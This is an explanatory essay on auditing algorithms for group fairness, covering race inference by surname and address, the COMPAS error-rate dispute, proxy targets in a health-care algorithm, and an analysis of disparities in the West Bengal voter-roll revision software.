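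Much of the formal theory of auditing studies flag-rate gaps, which can be measured without true answers. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, choose this measure because it depends only on a system's outputs. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) leaves it out because missing answers don't affect it. But measuring a flag-rate gap still requires knowing each person's group, which many records don't include.

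### Guessing a person's group

US lenders generally may not ask applicants about their race, except on mortgage applications, and the IRS does not record taxpayers' race. Auditors therefore often use inferred group labels, which are guesses based on names, addresses or similar clues.

The most common American method for estimating a person's group is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. It uses census data on which groups people with each surname belong to and where each group lives. Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname belong to group A and 40% to group B, and a person with that surname lives in a neighbourhood that is home to 1% of all members of A and 4% of all members of B. Multiplying these shares gives 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006 for A and 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.016 for B. The probability that this person belongs to B is 0.016 / 0.022, or 73%. The auditor can then label the person B,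 or count them as 0.73 of a member of B and 0.27 of a member of A.

The calculation assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each group. This is often untrue, for instance because relatives who share a surname live near each other (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026, *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*). Regulators have still relied on the method in major cases, including to support a $98 million settlement with the car-loan company Ally (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019, *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*).

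### How wrong labels dilute a gap

If labelling mistakes have nothing to do with the outcome, they shrink the measured gap by a predictable amount. Let p be the true flag rate in group A and q the true flag rate in group B. Of the people labelled A, a share a really belong to A and the rest belong to B. Of the people labelled B, a share b really belong to B. Each labelled group's flag rate is then a mixture of the true rates:

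flag rate of people labelled A = a × p + (1 − a) × q

flag rate of people labelled B = b × q + (1 − b) × p

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the dilution formula:

measured gap = (a + b − 1) × true gap

Lamy, Zhong and colleagues prove an equivalent result in *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (2019). For example, if the true flag rates are 12% and 4%, with a = 0.90 and b = 0.95, the labelled groups have rates of 11.2% and 4.4%. The measured gap is then 6.8 percentage points, or 85% of the true gap of eight. An auditor who knows a and b can recover the true gap by dividing the measured gap by a + b − 1, which is 0.85 here. If a and b add up to 1, the labels contain no information about group membership and the measured gap is zero.

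The formula's a and b, which are shares of the labelled groups, are easy to confuse with shares of the true groups. A company might advertise the latter, saying that its software correctly labels 90% of minority members and 95% of majority members. If the minority makes up 5% of a population of 10,000, the software correctly labels 450 of the 500 minority members but also labels 475 majority members as minority. Only 49% of the people labelled minority are in fact minority members, and the measured gap is 48% of the true one.

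The formula also works for error-rate gaps, but with different values of a and b. For gaps in false positive rates, the auditor has to calculate a and b among people who should not be flagged.

### When labelling mistakes follow the outcome

The formula fails if the same thing causes both the flag and the wrong label. Suppose a district has 10,000 majority voters and 1,000 minority voters, and 200 of the minority voters have names with unusual spellings. The election program looks for mismatched spellings and wrongly flags 40% of those 200 people, but only 2% of everyone else. The auditor's software mislabels the same 200 people as majority because of their unusual spellings, and labels everyone else correctly.

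| | People | Flagged | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly minority | 1,000 | 96 | 9.6% |
| Truly majority | 10,000 | 200 | 2.0% |
| Labelled minority | 800 | 16 | 2.0% |
| Labelled majority | 10,200 | 280 | 2.7% |

The true gap is 7.6 percentage points, with the minority worse off, but in the labelled data the majority is slightly worse off. Here a is 1 and b is 0.98, so the dilution formula predicts that the auditor will measure 98% of the true gap. Instead, the auditor misses the gap entirely, even though the labels are right for over 98% of people, because nearly all the wrongly flagged minority voters are among the few people with wrong labels. Analysts of Indian voter rolls need to watch for this, since names there can have several spellings in Latin letters.

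Equal results for inferred groups don't prove equal results for the true groups, as *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) shows with counterexamples.

Mistakes in guessing people's race can also exaggerate a gap. Xin and colleagues matched about 1.85 million North Carolina voters, who had stated their race, with the average car insurance price for their area, age and gender. On average, Black voters' prices were $2.66 a month higher than White voters'. The researchers then replaced the voters' stated race with guesses from their names and addresses. Of the people labelled Black, 73.9% were Black, and of those labelled White, 86.1% were White. The dilution formula for two groups would predict a measured gap of about $1.60. When the researchers also allowed for the other racial groups, the gap expected from dilution alone was $1.71, but they measured a gap of $3.42.

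The likely reason is that the method tends to assign people to the largest group in their neighbourhood, so it mislabels many Black people in mostly White areas and many White people in mostly Black areas. The labels therefore partly measured where people lived, and in this dataset the price depends heavily on the area. The gap was still too large after the researchers adjusted for age, gender and local income, poverty and unemployment.

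In another test on North Carolina voters, *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) compared the shares of Black and White voters registered as Democrats. The true gap was 54.6 percentage points, but the standard method gave 24.1. The estimate was too low because the method treats people with the same surname and neighbourhood as equally likely to be Democrats, whatever their race, but Black voters are more likely to be Democrats than White neighbours with the same surname.

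McCartan and colleagues developed a correction that raised the estimate to 48.5 points. It assumes that surnames have no effect of their own, so two people of the same race in the same area are equally likely to be Democrats whatever their surnames. That assumption is reasonable for party registration but wrong for the election program, which flags people because of how their names are spelled, so the correction could not fix that audit.

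### Bounds instead of a single figure

Kallus and colleagues prove that no amount of data can determine the gap between groups without further assumptions if names and addresses predict neither a person's group nor the outcome perfectly. They recommend reporting bounds, the lowest and highest gaps that fit the data.

The method uses group counts to work out how many of the flagged people could belong to the minority. Suppose the census records 95 of a neighbourhood's 100 voters as minority, and the program flags 20 voters there. Only five voters belong to the majority, so at least 15 of the 20 flagged voters must belong to the minority. In a second neighbourhood of 100 voters, five belong to the minority and the program flags five voters. Anywhere from none to all of the flagged voters there could belong to the minority.

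Across the two neighbourhoods, the program flagged between 15 and 25 of the 100 minority voters and between 0 and 10 of the 100 majority voters, so the minority's flag rate was higher by between 5 and 25 percentage points. An auditor who assumed that the program treats neighbours alike would report a gap of 13.5 points, which might be right, but the data alone don't justify that figure.

The bounds are this narrow only because the neighbourhoods are so segregated. If the program flags 20 people in a more mixed neighbourhood, with 30 minority and 70 majority voters, it may have flagged only minority voters or only majority voters. The gap could be anything from 67 points against the minority to 29 points against the majority.

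Real data often resemble this mixed neighbourhood. Kallus and colleagues tested their method on 14,903 US mortgage applications, using the applicants' county and income to infer race. The method's bounds contained the true racial gap in approvals, which they knew from applicants' stated race, but were wide and included zero. Surnames might have narrowed the bounds, but the data had none.

An auditor can narrow the bounds by adding assumptions, preferably testable ones. Elzayn and colleagues did this for about 148 million US tax returns, because the method of Kallus and colleagues could not show whether the IRS audited Black taxpayers more or less often than others. They checked their assumptions on taxpayers whose stated race they could find in other government records. They concluded that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of everyone else.

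## When does a gap in error rates show unfair treatment?

Even a carefully measured gap in error rates does not settle whether a system treats a group unfairly. In 2016, critics and defenders of COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely US defendants are to reoffend, drew opposite conclusions from the same records. They disagreed about which rate should be equal across groups, though they hardly disputed each other's arithmetic.

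### The COMPAS dispute

*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how reporters at ProPublica, an American news organisation, tested the scores COMPAS gave defendants in Broward County, Florida, where the authorities used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters counted anything above 4 as a prediction that the person would reoffend. They then searched public records for new arrests within two years.

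| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, higher score (wrong flag) | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score (wrong pass) | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| **False positive rate** | 45% | 23% |
| **False negative rate** | 28% | 48% |
| **Precision** | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants because, among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have had a higher score. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that the right measure was precision, the share of higher scores that were correct, and that this was about equal for both groups. Other defenders pointed out that the scores were calibrated, meaning that Black and White defendants with the same score reoffended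 at about the same rate.

A judge who sees a high score wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, which precision measures, while a defendant who is not going to reoffend cares about the false positive rate, the chance of getting a high score anyway. ProPublica made this point in its reply to the company, where it argued that the results look very different to the people whom COMPAS wrongly classed as future criminals.

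Differences in criminal history explain only part of the gap. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of a higher score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White ones. After adjusting for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high.

### Why the measures conflict

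Chouldechova also showed that COMPAS could not have satisfied both sides. Take N people with base rate p. The number of right flags is N × p × (1 − false negative rate), and the number of wrong flags is N × (1 − p) × false positive rate. Precision fixes the ratio between them. If 60% of flags are right, there are 40 wrong flags for every 60 right ones, so in general:

wrong flags / right flags = (1 − precision) / precision

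Putting the two counts into this equation and rearranging gives Chouldechova's identity:

false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × (1 − false negative rate)

Suppose a program that flags people as likely to reoffend has a precision of 60% and a false negative rate of 35% in each of two groups. Its false positive rate in each group is the ratio of reoffenders to non-reoffenders, times the ratio of wrong flags to right ones, times the share of reoffenders it flags. In a group where half the people reoffend, that is 1 × 0.667 × 0.65, or 43%. In a group where 30% reoffend, it is 0.429 × 0.667 × 0.65, or 19%. Groups with different base rates cannot have the same precision, false negative rate and false positive rate unless the program makes no wrong flags, as with perfect prediction, or no right ones.

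At least one measure has to differ between the groups, and equalizing the others can greatly increase errors. If COMPAS had kept its precision at 59% for both groups and lowered the false positive rate for Black defendants to the White level, it would have missed about 70% of Black reoffenders instead of 28%. Chouldechova suggests that letting precision differ may be better in some cases. The invented election program has equal error rates in the North and South districts but unequal precision.

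*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) shows that two groups can have both equal flag rates and equal error rates only if their base rates match or the program flags people at random. According to *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), earlier work had already established that any two of equal flag rates, equal error rates and calibration conflict with each other. When base rates differ, a critic can therefore always find a measure on which a useful but imperfect system treats the groups differently. An auditor should choose and justify the measure before looking at the results.

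### The threshold objection

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that error rates are a poor test of fairness. In their view, a decision-maker should usually estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply the same threshold to everyone. Error rates will still differ between groups, because they depend on how risk is spread above and below the threshold in each group.

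In an invented example, a court knows every defendant's exact risk of reoffending and detains everyone whose risk is 25% or more. Each group has 1,000 people.

| Group | Risk of reoffending | Base rate | Precision | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 people at 10%, 500 at 40% | 25% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| B | 800 people at 10%, 200 at 40% | 16% | 40% | 14% | 50% |
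| C | 750 people at 20%, 250 at 40% | 25% | 40% | 20% | 60% |

The court treats people with the same risk identically, yet group A's false positive rate is nearly three times group B's. It is also twice group C's, although A and C have the same base rate. To see whether the court applies one standard, we need to look at people near the threshold (the margin), but error rates average over everybody. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. It also arose with the bank whose approved women defaulted less often than its approved men.

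A group's false positive rate can fall while its situation gets worse. Suppose police start arresting members of group A for minor drug offences, which brings 500 more people to court, each with a 10% risk of reoffending. The court releases them all. It still wrongly detains the same 300 people, but the number who would not reoffend has risen from 750 to 1,200, so the false positive rate drops from 40% to 25%.

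Corbett-Davies and Goel also object to what equalising the rates would require. Using the Broward County data, they estimated each defendant's risk of arrest for a violent crime and assumed a detention threshold of 25%, which means accepting four detentions to prevent one violent crime. Given that trade-off, the best way to equalise false positive rates would be to use thresholds of about 31% for Black defendants and 17% for White defendants. (They print these two figures the other way round, but their argument that White defendants would face too strict a standard only works in this order.) The court would detain a White defendant with a 20% risk and release a Black defendant with a 30% risk. Since most victims of violent crime know the offender, Black communities would suffer much of the harm from the extra releases.

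This is a good reason not to treat a gap in false positive rates as proof of discrimination. But the company's defence still fails, because Corbett-Davies and Goel show that calibrated scores can discriminate too. Suppose that in one neighbourhood half the loan applicants have a 5% risk of default and half have a 55% risk. A bank that ignores income and credit history could give them all a score of 30%, which is correct on average, and refuse everyone. If most minority applicants live in such neighbourhoods, the bank can turn away reliable minority borrowers and still show that a given score corresponds to the same default rate for every race.

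The gap also depends on how good the predictions are. In the example of groups with base rates of 50% and 30%, raising precision from 60% to 90% cuts the false positive rates from 43% and 19% to about 7% and 3%. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) proves the related result that more accurate classifiers are less affected by infra-marginality. COMPAS's predictions were correct about 65% of the time. The recorded base rates made some gap unavoidable, but the 21-point gap was partly the result of using a weak predictor for serious decisions.

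### Can the base rate be trusted?

Chouldechova's identity and the threshold objection both assume that the recorded outcomes are correct. ProPublica's records show who was arrested, not who committed a crime. Chouldechova cites 2015 FBI figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes, so some people with no new arrest probably did reoffend.

If police catch some groups more often than others, a biased tool can look fair. Suppose police arrest 75% of reoffenders in one neighbourhood and 50% in another, whatever their scores. In both places, 40% of people with high scores are arrested again, so the scores look equally accurate. But the share who actually reoffended is 53% in the heavily policed neighbourhood (0.40 / 0.75) and 80% in the other (0.40 / 0.50). The tool gives both groups high scores, even though the group in the heavily policed neighbourhood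 is much less likely to reoffend.

*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) reports ample evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest, especially for drug and traffic offences. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) used national surveys of drug use and crime to estimate how many offences never led to an arrest, and warns that judging risk tools on arrests alone can make them seem less biased than they are.

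The argument that uneven policing explains differences in rearrest rates is weaker for violent crime. In Broward County, police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of White defendants for violent offences. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) notes that the limited evidence does not suggest uneven policing is a major cause of such differences. The main COMPAS score predicts any new misdemeanour or felony, so uneven policing could distort it more than it would distort a score for violence alone.

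In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) say they know of no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate than others, and they conclude from a causal analysis that race itself raises COMPAS scores. They also argue that making such a tool fairer need not make it worse at predicting crime, because the usual estimates of lost accuracy are based on arrests, not actual crimes. This may be true, but it is hard to confirm because, as they acknowledge, reliable data exist only on arrests. Without data on offences, nobody can show that the groups' true crime rates are equal.

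Mistakes in the data matter too. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that an error in how ProPublica's reporters built their dataset had inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error barely affected the false positive and false negative rates, but it did affect precision, the measure COMPAS's developer preferred.

Engineers also cannot solve the problem by adjusting the records until the base rates match. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes an experiment in which Sariola and colleagues did this with hiring data. The groups then appeared equal on the usual measures, but data from audit studies still showed a disparity of about 10%.

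### An accurate score for the wrong thing

A system that predicts its target equally well for every group can still be unfair if the target is wrong. For example, a US health-care algorithm used the cost of care as a stand-in for the need for care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients in the top 3% of scores automatically qualified for a programme that gave them extra nursing support and easier access to appointments. The hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th percentile.

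The scores were fair as predictions of cost. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. COMPAS's defenders relied on the same kind of evidence. But at the cut-off for automatic entry, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of conditions, probably because they had more trouble getting care, or less trust in it. A program that predicted cost accurately would therefore underestimate how ill Black patients were.

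The researchers estimated the effect by simulating a correction. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The 46.5% is better read as a measure of the unfairness than as a forecast of what a better program would achieve, because the simulation used health information that a program would have to predict. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, present the figure as the result of replacing cost with a closer measure of need. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models that differed only in what they predicted, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group with the model that predicted cost and 26.7%, nearly double, with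 the one that predicted chronic conditions.

Doctors corrected little of this bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked patients at random from those with similar scores. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Working with the researchers, it changed the algorithm's target to a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the gap in illness between Black and white patients with the same scores by 84%.

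An auditor who accepted the manufacturer's target would have found nothing wrong. The researchers discovered the problem because they had medical records as well as scores and bills.

### Which error matters in which use

A flag can bring a penalty or a benefit. Chouldechova notes that US federal courts use one risk score to decide who gets help to avoid reoffending, so a high score there may be an advantage. An auditor should first find out what happens to people who are flagged, then compare groups on their rates of the error that does the most harm.

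**Wrongful accusation.** When a flag can lead to detention, a police investigation or a charge of cheating, the main measure is the false positive rate, because it is an innocent person's risk of being flagged. Chouldechova shows how to turn a gap in this rate into a difference in punishment. If defendants with high scores got 12 months in jail and those with low scores got none, a gap of 21 percentage points would keep the average Black defendant who was not going to reoffend in jail about two and a half months longer than a similar White defendant.

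Precision still matters because a judge or teacher needs to know how far to trust a flag. Differences in risk between groups can produce a gap in false positive rates, so an auditor who has the scores should also check whether people just above the threshold in each group turn out to be equally risky. If those in one group are much less risky, the system is holding that group to a stricter standard.

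When a flag brings medical care, a benefit or protection from abuse, the false negative rate usually matters most. A low flag rate may be a sign of harm in these cases, but a high one is not. The auditor has to measure false negatives against need. In the hospital's case, this is the share of the sickest patients in each group that the program missed, rather than the share of the most expensive ones. If places are limited, the auditor should also compare how ill the last patients admitted from each group are.

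When a flag can remove someone from the electoral roll, the main measure is the false positive rate among eligible voters, counted after any review or appeal. A false negative leaves an ineligible name on the roll, which does harm only if somebody votes under that name.

The threshold rule shows roughly how sure the office should be before it removes a name. If a wrong removal is k times as harmful as a missed one, the office should remove a name only when the probability that the person is ineligible is at least k / (k + 1). If k is 10, that threshold is about 91%. In North, only 51% of the program's flags are right, which is far below the threshold, so a flag may justify a closer look but not removal.

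A difference in base rates is also a weaker excuse for an error-rate gap here than in the COMPAS case. Some wrong predictions about defendants are unavoidable because nobody can look up whether a person will commit a crime next year. But officials can usually establish whether a voter is eligible by checking documents or visiting the address. If eligible voters in one language community lose their votes more often because clerks spelled their names inconsistently, the office can't defend this by saying that the community's roll also contains more outdated entries, because it could have checked each person before removing anyone.

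## What did outside analysts establish about the software that flagged voters in West Bengal?

The invented election program resembles one that the Election Commission of India has used. In 2025 and 2026 the Commission rebuilt the electoral roll of West Bengal, a state with about 77 million voters, in what it called a Special Intensive Revision. Its software compared voters' details with the state's 2002 roll and flagged millions of records that looked inconsistent, which the Commission called "logical discrepancies". The Commission has not publicly explained how the software works, so journalists and researchers have had to judge it mainly by its results.

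The economist Debraj Ray (2026), in *SIR and the BJP’s Bengal Majority*, traces what happened to the roll:

| Stage | Voters |
|---|---|
| Roll in October 2025 | 76.64 million |
| Removed by December (mostly as dead, moved or absent) | −5.82 million |
| Other additions and deletions | −0.36 million |
| Under adjudication on 28 February 2026 | −6.01 million |
| Restored after adjudication | +3.25 million |
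| Roll at the election | 67.70 million |

Voters marked "under adjudication" could not vote until a judicial officer cleared them. Of the 6.01 million such voters, the officers restored 3.25 million and deleted 2.72 million before the state voted in April 2026. Public records don't show what happened to the remaining 40,000 or so.

Ray calculates that these 2.72 million deletions did not decide the election. Even if everyone removed from the rolls had voted for the runner-up in their constituency, the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) would have lost 26 of its 207 seats and kept its majority.

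### From a 2002 list to a flag

The Reporters' Collective, a group of Indian investigative journalists, pieced the process together from internal records and interviews with officials:

1. The Commission digitised the paper rolls from 2002, most of which were in Bengali.
2. Software converted the Bengali names into English spelling.
3. Voters filled in a form that linked them to their own entry on the 2002 roll or to an older relative's. Local officers typed the forms into a database.
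4. The software searched for each link. It found none for about three million people, whom officials called "unmapped" and summoned to hearings to produce documents.
5. The software then checked the people who did have a link, and flagged anyone whose record broke one of its rules.

The software flagged a record if the relative's name did not match the 2002 entry or if the voter's name did not seem to fit their gender. It also flagged a record if a parent was less than 15 or more than 45 years older than the voter, if a grandparent was less than 40 years older, or if more than six voters had linked themselves to the same ancestor.

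The Wire, an Indian news site, reported how many people the main rules had flagged, out of a total of 13.4 million:

| Reason for the flag | People |
|---|---|
| Father's name does not match | 8.5 million |
| More than six voters linked to one person | 2.36 million |
| Age anomaly, such as "Elector Age > 45" | 1.93 million |
| Gender does not match | 1.29 million |
| Parent less than 15 years older | 1.08 million |

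These figures add up to more than 13.4 million, so some records must have broken more than one rule. Because mismatched fathers' names affected 63% of the people flagged, the way the software handles names is its most important part.

The number of people flagged went from 13.1 million in mid-December to 9.5 million in early January and about 13.6 million in February because the Commission altered the software during the revision. The software also ran in other states. Internal records that the Reporters' Collective obtained show that it initially flagged 41% of voters in Madhya Pradesh, compared with 17% in West Bengal, although The Week's *More Muslim voters deleted than Hindus in West Bengal's SIR list* (2026) describes the check as unique to West Bengal.

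A senior state official told the Reporters' Collective that nobody had tested the digitised rolls: "We don't know if the digitisation was 95% accurate or 60% accurate". One mistake became public because it affected Amartya Sen, the Nobel laureate in economics. The Bengali digit for 4 looks like an 8, and according to The Wire, the software seems to have confused the two. It calculated that Sen's mother was less than 15 years older than him, and officials sent him a notice.

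The Commission had reason to expect mistakes. In neighbouring Bihar, it had abandoned a program for finding duplicate voters, telling the Supreme Court that many of the suspected duplicates were not duplicates.

### Why a spelling rule affects some communities more

The name check applies the same rule to everyone, but some names are much more likely to fail it. Many members of the Oraon, a tribal community, spell their surname "Xalxo" in English. The 2002 roll has the name in Bengali script, which the software converts by sound into "Khalkho". The Reporters' Collective found that the software flags these voters because the two spellings don't match.

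Abbreviations have the same effect. "Mohammed" on one roll may be "Md" on the other, and "Sheikh" may be "Sk". In Bengali, people often shorten "Abdul" to its first letter and a punctuation mark, so a program can translate "Abdul Jabbar" as "Ah! Jabbar". Sabir Ahamed, founder of the Kolkata research organisation Sabar Institute, gives this example in Alt News' *Others affected too but Muslims disproportionately targeted in Bengal SIR*.

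Technical experts consulted by The Wire suspect that the software lacked good "fuzzy matching", which accepts names that are nearly the same. Fuzzy matching would help with "Hossain" and "Hussain", which differ by one letter. But turning "Xalxo" into "Khalkho" takes four single-letter changes, and turning "Mohammed" into "Md" takes six. A program loose enough to accept those pairs would also accept many pairs of different names. The software would instead need a list of equivalent spellings for each community, which any local officer knows.

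Hindu names can fail the check too. The software flagged people who had switched between "Chattopadhyay" and "Chatterjee", two forms of the same surname. How much the rule affects a community depends on how many of its members have names with more than one form.

### What Alt News counted

The Commission publishes the rolls only as scanned images, which it says protects voters' privacy and prevents misuse. About one entry in ten has "under adjudication" printed diagonally across it, often over the name. Alt News, an Indian fact-checking website, had two AI models read the scans independently and compared the results. It then classified each voter's religion from their full name and graded its confidence in each label. Processing the first two constituencies cost about $141.

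Alt News later added four more constituencies, for a total of 1,281,764 voters, of whom 302,573 were under adjudication. It reported that 42.2% of Muslim voters and 3.5% of Hindu voters were under adjudication.

| Constituency | Muslim share of voters | Muslim share of those under adjudication | Muslims under adjudication | Hindus under adjudication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samserganj | 82% | 98.8% | 55.1% | 2.3% |
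| Mothabari | 69.5% | 97.4% | 54.2% | 3.0% |
| Manikchak | 49.4% | 97.4% | 50.6% | 1.2% |
| Baharampur | 26.9% | 61.6% | 10.8% | 2.4% |
| Bhabanipur and Ballygunge | 39.5% | 66.5% | about 19% | about 6% |

A gap as large as the 49 points in Manikchak can't be explained by chance, even after allowing for clustering. Flags cluster because relatives share names and neighbours share a local officer.

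Mistakes in guessing religion are not a plausible explanation either. The two groups in Manikchak would have had equal rates only if about 42,000 of the 63,689 flagged people whom Alt News labelled Muslim were Hindus. Muslim and Hindu names in Bengal are usually easy to tell apart, and Alt News rated 97.3% of its own labels for flagged Muslims in the first two constituencies as high-confidence. However, Alt News did not compare the labels with voters' stated religion.

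Manikchak and Baharampur had the same revision under the same rules, yet a Muslim voter in Manikchak was nearly five times as likely to be under adjudication as one in Baharampur. For Hindu voters, the rate of adjudication was higher in Baharampur. Muslims in both places use names such as "Md" and "Sheikh", so spelling conventions can't fully explain the difference.

Alt News did not choose its constituencies at random, and its 12-to-1 ratio is probably too high for the state as a whole. Prothom Alo's *In West Bengal, 65pc Muslim voters excluded in 3rd phase of SIR* reports that Muslims made up 65% of the voters under adjudication. They were 27% of the state's population in the 2011 census, so a Muslim voter was roughly five times as likely as a non-Muslim voter to be under adjudication.

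The figures also reflect decisions officials made after the software flagged voters. Alt News treats "under adjudication" and "logical discrepancy" as the same category, but by late February officials had held hearings and cleared many of the people the software had flagged. The gap could have arisen in the software, the hearings or both.

### Earlier lists and other groups

Researchers at the Sabar Institute obtained some of the original discrepancy lists from local officers, so their study helps distinguish the software's effects from those of the hearings. They used a machine-learning model to classify the names and compared three lists from the same constituencies, according to Rediff's *Muslim names in LD lists exceed population share in 4 Kolkata seats* (2026).

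| Muslim share of | Bhabanipur | Ballygunge |
|---|---|---|
| Population or electorate (estimate) | 20% | 50% |
| People removed in December | 23% | 42% |
| Unmapped voters | 26% | 44% |
| Logical discrepancies | 52% | 77.5% |

In two more constituencies, Kolkata Port and Metiabruz, Muslims made up an estimated 50% and 60% of voters or residents but 82% and 87% of the logical discrepancies.

If the study's model had simply labelled too many people Muslim, the Muslim share should have been too high in all three lists, but it rose sharply only in the discrepancy list. The results also agree closely with Alt News's later count, in which Muslims were 52% of those under adjudication in Bhabanipur and 76% in Ballygunge. This suggests that most of the imbalance in these two seats existed before the hearings ended. The lists may be incomplete because officers provided them informally.

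Other checks affected different communities. Ahamed says 14.3% of voters were unmapped in Matua areas, home to a largely Hindu community of low caste status, compared with less than 2% of Muslims in the border districts. Muslims there had unusually good links to the 2002 roll, but the new rules then flagged them in large numbers. Ahamed believes someone instructed the software to mark Muslim names but offers no direct evidence.

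The Wire's analysis covers the whole state, but only at the district level. The correlation between a district's Muslim share and the share of its voters called to hearings was 0.79, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. In Murshidabad, which is about 66% Muslim, officials called 30% of voters. In Bankura and Purulia, which are about 8% Muslim, they called between 10% and 13%.

The Wire found a correlation of 0.64 between the presence of Scheduled Tribes in a district and flags for a parent less than 15 years older than the voter. Scheduled Tribes are indigenous communities that Indian law recognises for special protection. The Wire points out that some tribal mothers did give birth before turning 15, in which case the software flagged accurate records. Name mismatches were also common in the northern hills, where Gorkha and tribal voters may write "Tshering" or "Shering"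 and use the clan names "Subba" and "Limbu" interchangeably.

This is weaker evidence than the figures for Muslims. A district with many tribal voters could have many flagged voters because of its other residents, or because its old rolls were badly scanned. Someone would have to classify individual voters, as Alt News did, to find out whether tribal voters themselves were flagged more often.

Most of the imbalance between men and women seems to have arisen outside adjudication. Women made up 61.8% of everyone deleted or under adjudication, according to Sabar Institute data reported in BehanBox's *Over 61 lakh women dropped from Bengal voter rolls* (2026). In the institute's later analysis of 2.7 million adjudication cases, women made up 51%, according to Scroll.in's *Muslims accounted for 70% of 27 lakh voters under adjudication* (2026).

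### How wrong the flags would have to be

All these figures are flag rates. Outside analysts don't know which voters should have been flagged, so they can't measure any gap in error rates. But the gap in flag rates is large enough to limit what the error rates could have been.

In Alt News's six constituencies, on average, 422 of every 1,000 Muslim voters and 35 of every 1,000 Hindu voters were under adjudication. If we assume for now that everyone else was eligible, the false positive rate for Hindus is at most 3.5%, and it would be that high only if all 35 flags were wrong.

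For Muslims to have a rate that low, no more than 21 of the 422 flagged Muslims could be eligible. Together with the 578 unflagged Muslims, that makes 599 eligible people, of whom 21 (3.5%) would have been wrongly flagged. So the false positive rate was higher for Muslims than for Hindus unless at least 401 of the 422 flagged Muslims, or about 95%, were ineligible.

With flag rates m for Muslims and h for Hindus, the general formula is:

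share of flagged Muslims who must be ineligible = 1 − [h × (1 − m)] / [m × (1 − h)]

The bound is 99% for Manikchak and 80% for Baharampur. It favors the Commission because it assumes that every flag on a Hindu was a mistake. If some of those flags were correct, even more of the flagged Muslims would have to be ineligible.

The assumption about unflagged voters has little effect on the result. If the same share of unflagged Hindus and Muslims were ineligible, the result would still be 95%. If a tenth of unflagged Hindus were ineligible but no unflagged Muslims were, it would fall only to 94.5%.

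### What adjudication showed

Across the state, the judicial officers deleted the names of 45% of the people under adjudication and restored 54%, both far below 95%. The Week's *Voters in the dark as 90.82 lakh names deleted from West Bengal* (2026) gives almost the same totals.

The comparison is clearest in Manikchak. Ray's figures show that the officers deleted 23,726 people there. Even if all of them were Muslims, that is only 37% of the flagged Muslims, and the false positive rates would be equal only if 99% were ineligible. The officers must have cleared nearly 40,000 Muslims, less any whose cases they left undecided. If those decisions were right, the software and the hearings together had wrongly flagged at least 39% of Manikchak's eligible Muslim voters. The rate for Hindus can't have been much above 1.2%.

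In Bhabanipur, the officers deleted 3,875 people, of whom 1,554 were Muslims, according to a Sabar Institute study in The Quint's *In Mamata Banerjee's Bhabanipur Seat, '40% of Deleted Voters Are Muslims'*. Muslims' 40% share of the deletions is twice their share of the electorate. But Alt News had counted 8,083 Muslims and 7,535 others under adjudication there, so the officers deleted 19% of the flagged Muslims and 31% of the other flagged voters. This suggests that Muslims were flagged on weaker grounds than other voters.

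That pattern doesn't seem to hold across the state. If Muslims were 65% of the people under adjudication and 70% of those deleted, the officers deleted about 49% of flagged Muslims and 39% of others. The 65% and 70% figures are rounded and come from different sources, so the difference could be smaller. In Nandigram, where Muslims are a quarter of the population, they made up 95.5% of the deletions in seven of the published lists, according to Sabar Institute findings reported in Scroll.in's *Bengal SIR*.

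At one booth in the village of Boro Gobra, Alt News found that 340 of the 358 people under adjudication had been deleted from the roll, and all 340 were Muslims. A deletion doesn't prove that a voter was ineligible, and some of the people officers deleted later proved their case. Mohtab Sheikh, a candidate for the state assembly, could not file nomination papers until a tribunal ordered officials to restore his name. The tribunal found a "data inconsistency" in his father's details but no valid ground for excluding him. Any other mistaken deletions of Muslims would raise the group's false positive rate further.

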